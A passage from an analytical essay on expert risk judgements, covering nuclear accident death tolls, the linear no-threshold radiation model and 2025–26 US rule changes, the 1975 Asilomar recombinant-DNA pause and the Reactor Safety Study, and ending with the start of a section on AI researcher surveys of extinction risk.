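The estimates of 4,000 and 60,000 deaths are compatible, because the larger one mostly comes from applying a tiny risk to hundreds of millions of people who lived far from the reactor. UNSCEAR declined to make any such projection for people with low doses because it considered the uncertainties unacceptable, but it did not conclude that there would be no deaths. Even the Forum's 4,000 deaths would be hard to detect among the 100,000 or more cancer deaths expected in the same group anyway.

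Higher estimates of Chernobyl's death toll greatly increase the nuclear death rate but still leave it below coal's. If Chernobyl eventually kills 16,000 people, the rate in the table rises from 0.03 to 0.19 deaths per TWh. This is arguably the fairer figure, since the coal deaths are projections too. With 60,000 deaths the rate is 0.64, still less than a quarter of the rate for gas. A 2009 book by Yablokov and colleagues put the deaths by 2004 at 985,000, which would give a rate of about 10, above gas but below coal. They attributed differences in death rates between more and less contaminated regions to radiation, although the Soviet collapse was also shortening lives at the time. Radiation scientists have generally rejected their estimate.

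### Fukushima and the next accident

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Ten years later UNSCEAR's chair, Gillian Hirth, said that researchers had documented no harm to residents' health that they could attribute directly to radiation (UN Information Service, 2021). The committee also thought that any future cancers from the radiation were unlikely to be discernible. As with Chernobyl, this does not rule out some deaths, too few to show up in the statistics.

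UNSCEAR attributed the many thyroid cancers found in Fukushima's children to sensitive ultrasound screening, not radiation, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. When doctors scan hundreds of thousands of healthy children, they find small tumours that would otherwise have gone unnoticed for years or for life. World Nuclear News' *Latest data confirms 'indiscernible' impact of Fukushima radiation*, an industry account of the same UNSCEAR report, adds that UNSCEAR found no credible evidence of extra stillbirths or birth defects and did not expect a discernible rise in cancer among the plant's workers. In 2018 the Japanese government agreed to compensate the family of one worker who had died of lung cancer, under rules that do not require proof that radiation was the cause.

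Most of the deaths that Our World in Data attributes to Fukushima resulted from the evacuation. Many of those who died were elderly or ill people who had been moved out of hospitals and care homes at short notice. The evacuation deaths make up about 84% of the deaths that Our World in Data uses to calculate its death rate for nuclear power. UNSCEAR's conclusion does not cover them. It also does not cover distress, stigma and the loss of homes, which Japan's Ministry of the Environment notes were outside the committee's purpose. People who cite UNSCEAR to show that Fukushima hurt nobody are therefore misusing its conclusion.

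The evacuation also shows that the dispute over small doses has practical consequences. Waddington and colleagues (2017) compared the life expectancy that evacuees gained by avoiding radiation with the cost of moving them, and concluded that long-term relocation was not justified for any of Fukushima's evacuees. Officials in March 2011 did not know how much more radiation would escape, so this finding is a better criticism of keeping people away for years than of moving them in the first week.

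Two large accidents are a small sample for predicting a third. Engineers had tried to calculate the chance of a severe accident before either happened, most famously in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. But even if another accident as deadly as Chernobyl happened now, nuclear power would still have a lower death rate than fossil fuels. If Chernobyl's toll is 16,000, the rate would rise from 0.19 to about 0.35 deaths per TWh. Chernobyl and Fukushima also each forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, which a death rate does not measure.

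### The European assessment of 2021

The European Union had to decide whether to include nuclear power in its taxonomy, a list of investments that count as environmentally sustainable. To qualify, an activity must not significantly harm any of several environmental goals. The European Commission asked its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), to apply that test. In March 2021 the JRC reported that it found no scientific evidence that nuclear power harms health or the environment more than the electricity sources already on the list, which included wind, solar and hydropower.

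Two expert groups then reviewed the JRC's work for the Commission. A group of radiation-protection experts appointed under the Euratom treaty broadly endorsed it. The Scientific Committee on Health, Environmental and Emerging Risks agreed with much of it but objected that an energy source can do less harm than another and still do significant harm. The committee also doubted that European rules could protect people near uranium mines, most of which are outside Europe.

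Germany's nuclear waste regulator, BASE, argued that the JRC had given too little weight to severe accidents, had treated waste disposal as closer to solved than it is, and had barely considered the spread of nuclear weapons. Other critics pointed out that the JRC carries out research under the Euratom treaty, which commits its members to developing nuclear power.

The critics mainly objected to the standard of comparison and to what the JRC had left out, and said little about how many people nuclear power has killed. The scientific committee's objection seems right on a careful reading of the legal test, but it would apply equally to hydropower, whose dams have also failed and killed thousands. The EU added nuclear power to the taxonomy in 2022, subject to conditions on waste and safety, and its General Court rejected a challenge by Austria in 2025.

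### The linear no-threshold model

Scientists measure the health effect of radiation in sieverts (Sv) or, more often, thousandths of a sievert (mSv). The average person receives about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources such as radon and cosmic rays. Many studies use the gray (Gy), which measures the energy the body absorbs. For the gamma rays that most nuclear workers encounter, one gray is equivalent to one sievert.

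Nobody seriously disputes that large doses cause cancer. *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE*, a study of French nuclear workers, describes the effect as well established above 100 milligrays, while the shape of the relationship below that dose remains open. The linear no-threshold (LNT) model fills the gap with a straight line. It assumes that the extra risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero, so that no dose is completely safe. Using a round figure of 5% for the risk of fatal cancer per sievert,

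extra risk of death = 0.05 × dose in sieverts

Suppose that each of 500 million people receives 0.1 mSv, about as much as on a return flight across the Atlantic. The linear no-threshold model gives each person an extra risk of death of 0.05 per sievert × 0.0001 sieverts, or one in 200,000. Multiplied by 500 million people, that is 2,500 deaths. If there is a threshold for harm above 0.1 mSv, the number of deaths is zero.

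Counting the deaths cannot settle the matter. About one person in five dies of a solid cancer, so some 100 million of these people would die of one anyway, and 2,500 more deaths could not be distinguished from the ordinary variation from year to year. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, bases its dose limits on the LNT model but advises against using such multiplications to predict deaths.

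Measuring the effects of smaller doses also requires much larger studies. Halving the dose halves the effect, and detecting an effect half the size takes about four times as many people. In an example from Brenner and colleagues (2003), if a study needs 500 people to measure the effect of 1,000 mSv, it would need 50,000 for 100 mSv and about five million for 10 mSv.

### Two academies, two conclusions

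In 2005 national academies in the United States and Europe reviewed much the same evidence and disagreed about the risk from low doses of radiation. The American review, BEIR VII, appeared in final form as the National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006). Its committee concluded that the evidence supported the LNT model and that even the smallest dose could cause a small increase in risk. The committee estimated that if 100 people each received 100 mSv, about one would develop cancer as a result, and about 42 would develop it from other causes.

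The French Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine doubted that the model was valid for doses below 100 mSv, and especially below 10 mSv. They accepted that it might be convenient for regulators, but not that it described what happens in the body.

Most of the disagreement was about biology. A single particle of radiation can break both strands of a cell's DNA, and cells sometimes repair such breaks wrongly. The American committee saw no reason for the chance of a faulty repair to fall to zero at low doses. The French academies argued that the body can repair damaged cells or let them die when there are few of them, but that a large dose can overwhelm these defences. If so, extrapolating in a straight line from data on atomic-bomb survivors would exaggerate the danger of small doses. The academies also cited animal experiments in which low doses had no effect or seemed to protect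 against cancer.

Hormesis, the idea that small doses of radiation do some good, has less support. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* is sympathetic to the idea, but the evidence it describes is not very encouraging. An early report found low rates of lung cancer among people living around the radon-rich Japanese spa of Misasa, but a later one that divided residents by the radon level in their homes found no difference in cancer deaths. The review also describes studies from the United States and elsewhere in which regions with more natural radiation had less cancer, but notes that these regions are often at high altitude, where the air is cleaner.

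### The INWORKS study

The academies had to rely heavily on data from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, most of whom received their dose in an instant. Nuclear workers usually receive theirs in small amounts over many years, which is closer to the kind of exposure regulators care about. The largest recent study of these workers, the International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS), pools records from France, Britain and the United States.

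In *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023) followed 309,932 people who had worked in the nuclear industry for at least a year and worn radiation badges. They obtained causes of death from registries and death certificates, and compared workers who had received different doses but were of the same country, age, sex, period of birth, social class and length of employment. Over an average of almost 35 years, 28,089 of the workers died of solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood and bone marrow).

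The rate of death from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval from 27% to 77%. The average nuclear worker's dose over a whole career was far lower, at 17.7 milligrays, and at that dose the increase is less than 1%. By rough arithmetic, radiation caused perhaps 250 of the 28,089 deaths. The study had to be very large to detect such a small effect among so many other cancers.

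The results at lower doses are the most relevant to the LNT dispute. When Richardson and colleagues restricted the INWORKS analysis to cumulative doses below 100 milligrays, the estimated increase was 112% per gray, with an interval from 45% to 180%. This is difficult to reconcile with a threshold near 100 milligrays. Below 20 milligrays the estimate was 130% per gray, but the interval ran from −133% to 406%, so these data are compatible both with no effect and with an effect several times as large as expected under LNT.

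Smoking could bias a study like this if workers with higher doses also smoked more. The researchers had no records of who smoked, so they checked indirectly. When they left out lung cancer, the estimate fell only slightly, to 46% per gray. They also looked at chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low doses of radiation are not known to cause, and found an increase of 12% per gray. That small increase suggests smoking had little effect on the results, but the interval reached 68%, so the second check could easily have missed some confounding.

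More puzzlingly, the estimate was 20% per gray for workers hired before 1958 and 122% for those hired later. Early badges were less accurate, which may explain part of the difference. In *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality*, Daniels, Bertke and colleagues (2024) found no statistically significant variation in risk with age or time since exposure. They still found a difference between early and later hires after allowing for the early hires' longer follow-up.

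Other studies also point to a risk, though sometimes a smaller one. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, studied 167,003 British radiation workers, many of whom are also in INWORKS, and found that deaths from cancers other than leukaemia rose 28% per sievert. Richardson and colleagues noted that the estimate for workers at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium complex, was three to four times lower than theirs. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *INWORKS* cites a 2022 analysis of atomic-bomb survivors that found 44% per gray, close to the INWORKS figure. The Commission concluded that the INWORKS study supported continued use of the LNT model and called for no immediate action.

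Studies of the bomb survivors and the workers thus give similar results despite very different exposures and sources of error, so the LNT model is a reasonable guide for doses of several tens of millisieverts. Below about 10 mSv the model is an assumption, which makes any estimate of deaths that depends on such doses uncertain.

### American rules in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, to reconsider the LNT model. The order described the model and a rule derived from it, ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), as lacking a "sound scientific basis". ALARA requires plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses as far below the legal limits as they reasonably can.

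Some specialists had long wanted such a change. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory, a government centre for reactor research, recommended dropping ALARA. Its researchers wrote that studies had "consistently failed" to show significant effects below 100 mSv at low dose rates, according to the American Nuclear Society's *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* (2025). The INWORKS result for doses below 100 milligrays, published two years earlier, contradicts that claim.

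The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the model in its July 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. It acknowledged that biological defences complicate a straight-line relationship between dose and risk, but found "no consensus-supported, regulation-ready alternative". It also found no scientific consensus on a threshold, and cited a 2020 analysis that put any threshold at no more than 10 mSv, well below the 50 mSv that a worker may receive in a year. In 2021, the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon the model, noting that no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation. Its 2026 position is more telling because the president had made it clear that he wanted a different answer.

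The NRC proposed removing ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". It argued that inspectors and companies were treating "reasonably achievable" as "possible", and that this had cost a lot of money for little benefit. Existing dose limits would stay, although the NRC could allow higher limits for the public in particular cases. Below the limits, employers would have fixed duties instead of ALARA. Zhang (2026), in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, lists these as training for workers who may receive more than 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring above 5 mSv.

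Employers could also refuse further precautions that cost too much, with $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable limit. A person-rem is a hundredth of a sievert received by one person. At a 5% risk of death per sievert, it takes 2,000 person-rem to cause one death, so the limit is about $10 million per death avoided. The calculation depends on the LNT model, without which the NRC would have no way to value a small reduction in dose.

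Critics fear that doses will drift up towards the limits, which are not very protective according to the model. A worker who received 50 mSv every year for 40 years would accumulate 2 Sv and an extra 10% risk of fatal cancer. The INWORKS workers averaged less than half of one year's limit over their entire careers, so something other than the limits has kept doses low. The NRC expects industry practice and the new duties to keep them low. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* pointed out that the agency had confirmed the science while weakening the rule that follows from it. In May, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel had warned in *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection* (2026) that the administration was giving visibility to hormesis, which he called a fringe theory.

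It is less clear what the Energy Department has done at its own sites. In January 2026 a spokesperson said that it had not removed or modified ALARA (ExchangeMonitor, *DOE denies ditching ALARA*, 2026). By July, an Associated Press story reported that the department had already stopped using it (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, 2026). The NRC's rule was still a proposal in early December 2026. The final version is planned for 17 February 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

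The industry wants more, and in November 2026 its trade body, the World Nuclear Association, complained of a "double standard" in which governments ignore small doses from food and flights but regulate equally small ones from nuclear plants (World Nuclear News, *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry*, 2026). The comparison is fair as far as risk goes, since the effect of radiation on a cell does not depend on where it came from. But people choose to fly and usually do not choose to live near a reactor, and whether that should matter is not a scientific question.

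### Whether to build more plants

Even supporters of new reactors disagree about whether looser radiation rules would help get them built. Katy Huff, who supports nuclear power, ran nuclear energy policy at the Energy Department under President Biden. In an article summarised in the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026), she argued that weakening the rules without new evidence would not speed up construction. The NRC's figures support her argument. The agency expects the change to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is tiny compared with the price of a reactor, though it could not quantify every benefit.

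The accident record also doesn't settle by itself whether to build a reactor, because the number of lives saved depends on what the reactor replaces. Replacing a coal plant saves many lives, on any plausible estimate of Chernobyl's toll. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) calculated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by 2009, assuming that coal and gas would otherwise have supplied the electricity. If the alternative is a wind farm, a reactor prevents few deaths, and the decision depends on other factors.

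Cost is probably the most important of them. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were supposed to cost about $14 billion but cost about $35 billion, and they entered service seven years late. In 2025 the investment bank Lazard estimated the unsubsidised cost of electricity from new American reactors at $141 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with $38 to $78 for large solar farms. Opponents of new reactors, such as the physicist Amory Lovins, argue that the same money would cut more carbon emissions if it were spent elsewhere.

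Supporters reply that comparing costs per megawatt-hour leaves out the batteries, power lines and spare capacity that a system with a lot of solar power needs, because solar farms produce nothing at night. Sepulveda and colleagues (2018) modelled electricity systems with no carbon emissions and found that including sources able to run at any time, such as nuclear power, reduced total costs by 10% to 62%. The size of the saving depends on future battery and reactor prices. Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that reactor construction costs had fallen over time in South Korea while they rose in the United States, so the American experience need not apply everywhere.

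Experts on nuclear waste mostly agree that spent fuel is best buried in stable rock several hundred metres down. The United States has produced a modest amount, about 90,000 tonnes in more than 60 years of nuclear power, but the fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Governments have also found it very hard to choose a site. The United States spent decades studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada before the Obama administration abandoned it. Finland has got furthest, with a repository in the bedrock at Onkalo. Some experts see Finland's progress as proof that the problem is political and solvable. Others think that producing more waste before there is somewhere to put it is unfair to people living thousands of years from now.

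Specialists also disagree on a factual question, whether civilian nuclear power contributes to the spread of nuclear weapons. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and reprocessing spent fuel yields plutonium that can be used in bombs. Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons, partly because such programmes attract outside scrutiny and make sanctions more costly. Both researchers had only a few dozen relevant countries to study. The risk also varies greatly with location. Another reactor in France, which already has nuclear weapons, would add almost nothing to the risk, but a first enrichment plant in a country with hostile neighbours could add a great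 deal.

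## Expert judgements of 1975 on recombinant DNA and reactor accidents

Today's agreement that the GM foods on sale are safe to eat, and that nuclear power has caused few deaths, rests largely on decades of use. In 1975 experts had very little experience to draw on. Biologists had been joining genes from different organisms for about three years, and American power reactors of the usual kind had run for a combined total of about 200 years. Many biologists feared infections and cancers that did not occur. The best-known team of reactor engineers calculated a very small chance of a serious accident but understated the uncertainty in its estimate.

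### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, as they do to produce GM crops. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Pollack was worried about putting such genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, because escaped bacteria might spread a cancer virus.

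By 1974 several laboratories were planning similar work. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science*, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The 11 signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they did not estimate how likely harm was.

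Many scientists protested the moratorium, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This doesn't show that they all thought the experiments dangerous, since even someone who considered the danger remote could accept a short delay. Some biologists still resented the delay. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who had argued at an earlier meeting that precautions would slow cancer research and that "it behooves us to accept some risk".

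### The Asilomar conference

About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg drew up the final list of participants, who were mostly molecular biologists. They knew a great deal about genes, but they had to assess the risk of infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled bacteria that cause epidemics. The panel members admitted they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague also presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used, was unlikely to pass its new genes to other gut bacteria. But Stanley Falkow, an expert on bacteria with medical training, was among the more cautious participants.

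James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions the panel proposed. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, feared that recommendations would harden into law. On the other side, the virologist Andrew Lewis alone wrote a minority report, arguing that work with animal viruses should wait for safer carriers of the new DNA. The activist group Science for the People asked for a longer moratorium in an open letter, saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate themselves without public involvement.

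Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, promoted using microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. People with very different fears could accept this idea because if escaped microbes died, it mattered less whether they would have been harmful.

The scientists also had reasons to agree that were unrelated to the evidence. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how courts might hold researchers liable for injuries and how government agencies might take over setting the rules. Fredrickson, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that year, writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite.

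In the final vote, only four or five people opposed the organisers' statement. They included Watson, Lederberg and Stanley Cohen, another signatory of the 1974 letter, who objected to endorsing a text without seeing its wording. With about 150 people present, this looks like a near consensus on policy. The participants agreed that research should resume and, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* explains, that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk. But they disagreed about the risk itself. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recall that some scientists were certain the research was courting disaster, while others thought it posed no risk at all.

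### Why the guidelines became looser

In 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and required strict containment for many others. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that Congress debated going further but passed no law. The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By then, several findings had made the original fears less plausible.

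Anderson's point about K-12 gained support in 1977, when specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious danger of turning the strain into one that caused epidemics. That year, teams led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts, who had both been at Asilomar, discovered that animal genes contain interruptions. Animal cells edit these out before using the gene to make a protein. Bacteria generally can't, so a random piece of animal DNA in a bacterium is unlikely to produce a working protein, let alone a dangerous one. At Asilomar, one panel had put experiments with such random pieces in its highest hazard category.

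NIH researchers also tested the fear about viruses by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself, according to results published in 1979. Biologists had also worried that moving genes between species might disrupt evolution, but Berg and Singer note that this concern faded when researchers found such exchanges in nature.

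By 1995, scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and most of the work was no longer regulated. Berg and Singer judged that those who had seen no risk had been right. Their judgement is fairly persuasive because they had helped to organise Asilomar out of worry about the risks. The strict rules may have prevented some accidents in the early years, but they cannot explain why no harm appeared after most of them were lifted. However, the record covers ordinary research and does not show that an organism designed to be dangerous would be harmless.

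It is harder to say whether the pause was a mistake. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by what scientists learned later, which seems right, since a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist. Containment also restricted some of the experiments that could show whether the danger was real, a drawback that was easy to miss in 1975. In a 1977 television interview quoted in the magazine Distillations, Berg said, "In that time and place it was the right thing to do," but he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it again.

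### How the Reactor Safety Study calculated the chance of a core melt

A core melt occurs when a reactor's fuel becomes hot enough to melt, which can release large amounts of radioactivity. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor is shut down, so it still needs cooling to prevent a melt. Early estimates of the risk were little more than guesses. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 poll of experts that put the chance of a very large accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. The government agency that published the figure admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability.

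From 1972 to 1975 Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed a team of 60 people who tried to replace such guesses with calculations. They published their results as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. American reactors had not had a core melt in about 200 reactor-years, but this was weak evidence that melts were rare. If the true rate had been one melt per 67 reactor-years, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none in 200.

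Rasmussen's team therefore divided accidents into steps for which data existed, much of it from other industries. They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system that may work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and works backwards to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. If either of two faults would disable the system, the analyst adds their probabilities, so two faults with a probability of 0.001 each give 0.002. If both have to occur, the analyst multiplies the probabilities.

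In one of the team's examples, a reactor overheats after a power cut. The plant loses power from the grid about once in five years, or 0.2 times a year. The probability that the backup cooling system then fails is 0.00015. The probability that power does not return within about an hour, in time to restart the normal cooling, is 0.2. Multiplying these gives

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006 core melts per year,

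or about one in 170,000 reactor-years. By combining all the sequences they had identified, the team arrived at one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactors, the United States would have a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

Multiplying failure probabilities can badly underestimate the danger if one cause can disable several systems. Suppose two pumps each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in a million. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the chance is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

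Rasmussen's team knew this and spent much of their effort looking for shared causes, but sometimes they had to guess. They estimated that an earthquake as strong as a plant was built to withstand had a one in 1,000 chance of disabling any given safety system. The chance of losing two systems was then one in a million if they failed independently and one in 1,000 if they always failed together. For lack of better information, the team took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about one in 30,000, and allowed for an error of up to 30 times in either direction. This was expert judgement, as in 1957, but readers could now see where the team had used it.

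The study's short summary for the public gave little sign of such guesses. It compared the chance that an accident at one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people with the chance that a meteor would. In a later history, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that the team had presented its low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

The regulatory staff who reviewed the 1974 draft of WASH-1400, in a document now held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, thought its accident probabilities were generally too high. Others wanted more research before anyone relied on such figures. A 1975 study by a group of physicists, summarised in Physics Today, did not review WASH-1400 but recommended a greatly expanded programme of reactor safety research.

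### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, the NRC appointed seven reviewers with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, with the physicist Harold Lewis as chairman. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that it was much less precise than the study claimed. Rasmussen's team had said its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of about five in either direction. For core melts, that would mean between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000 reactor-years.

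The reviewers found poor statistics, too little data and an inadequate treatment of failures with a shared cause. They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed as little as the study concluded. Other errors made the estimate too high. Rasmussen's team had often chosen cautious values and had not allowed for operators improvising, as they did during a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Nobody knew which errors were larger. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

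The reviewers nevertheless considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that any such calculation could give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience.

In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) praised the study as "a soundly based and impressive work". On 18 January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It continued to support the method, especially for comparing one accident sequence with another.

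Ten weeks later, on 28 March, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although little radioactivity reached the public. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human errors as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The study was therefore a useful guide to what might go wrong, even though its overall risk estimate was unreliable.

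### Predicted and observed core melts

Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared such predictions with experience. They put the world total at 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Taking the higher figure, the Reactor Safety Study's rate implies

15,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.75 core melts.

There had been three accidents with core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or five core melts if one counts each of Fukushima's three reactors. The world has now accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with no further core melts on this scale. The observed rate depends on what one counts:

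| What one counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide to 2012 | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Reactors worldwide to 2012 | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Accidents worldwide to 2026 | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors worldwide to 2026 | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Reactors worldwide to 2026, with three smaller fuel melts | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
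| American reactors to 2026 | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

The three smaller melts, at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, affected only part of the fuel. Whether to count them as core melts depends on how much fuel must melt to qualify.

The study estimated the average risk per reactor, which calls for counting each reactor that melted. Counting accidents is better for judging how much evidence there is, because a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima. Which reactors to include is also debatable. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled plants and never claimed to assess Chernobyl's very different design. But excluding every foreign reactor leaves only one core melt in the record.

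All the observed rates are about three to eight times the study's estimate, which puts them near the pessimistic end of its stated range or somewhat beyond it. Chance could account for some of the gap. If the true rate were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, there would still be about an 8% chance of three or more independent accidents in that time. The estimate was probably several times too low for the world's reactors, but there have been too few accidents to be sure. A better reason for calling the team overconfident is that the data could not support such a narrow range, whatever the true rate was, as Lewis and colleagues argued in 1978.

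Sornette and colleagues tried to get around the small numbers by examining 99 nuclear incidents between 1952 and 2009 that had killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. Incidents costing more than a billion dollars were about a hundred times as frequent as the older risk studies predicted. A loss ten times as large was only about five times as rare. But the incidents came from many kinds of nuclear facility, so they are a poor test of predictions about core melts in power reactors. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), co-written by Sornette, uses a larger database and reports that outside studies have almost universally found such risk calculations too optimistic.

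### What brought experts closer together

The biologists overestimated the danger of recombinant DNA, and the engineers were too confident in their estimate of the risk of reactor accidents. These cases show that experts can err in either direction when they have no track record to correct them, though two cases are too few to show which mistake is more common.

Experiments did much to settle the question about recombinant DNA. Researchers could give altered bacteria to mice in a sealed laboratory and learn within weeks whether the mice became infected. Years of uneventful use then persuaded most of the remaining doubters. Reactor engineers can test pumps and valves, but they can't measure by experiment how often reactors melt down. They learned much of what they know from running the plants and from accidents.

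After Three Mile Island, companies improved control rooms and trained operators on simulators. After Fukushima, many plants added portable pumps and stronger flood defences. Sornette and colleagues found that the rate of incidents fell by about 70% after Chernobyl, probably because of better safety measures, but those that occurred were as likely as before to become very costly. The world averages in the table combine old reactors with improved ones, so they may overstate the danger of a plant running today.

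Experts now largely agree that the method is useful, and according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission it plays a major part in American regulation. They have less reason to trust the smallest numbers it produces. In a later risk study, the Commission reported kinds of failure that engineers had barely recognised in 1975, such as leaking seals on coolant pumps. It also advised caution about any core-melt rate below one in 100,000 reactor-years. The calculated rate for a new reactor design in Finland is one in 500,000 reactor-years. If 400 reactors were that safe, the world would have one core melt every 1,250 years on average, so operating experience will not confirm the figure soon.

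## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

Rasmussen's team could at least divide a reactor accident into steps and find out how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on how AI might cause human extinction, so most published estimates come from asking experts. The best-known source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, has led four times since 2016. The latest published results date from October 2023, when at least half of the respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or more. The survey is good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

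### How the 2023 round worked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading venues. Five were conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI), because most machine-learning research appears at conferences, and the sixth was the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team wrote to everyone whose contact details it could find, roughly 20,000 people, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) took part.

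The respondents had more relevant expertise than the AAAS members Pew surveyed about GM food and nuclear power, because all of them had recently published peer-reviewed work on AI. But few specialised in its dangers. Only about 10% said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. Knowing how to train an AI model is also not enough to judge the risk, which depends partly on what companies, armies and governments do with the technology.

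The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. To keep the survey short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions, often in one of several randomly assigned wordings. If groups given different wordings differ in their answers by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from the wording.

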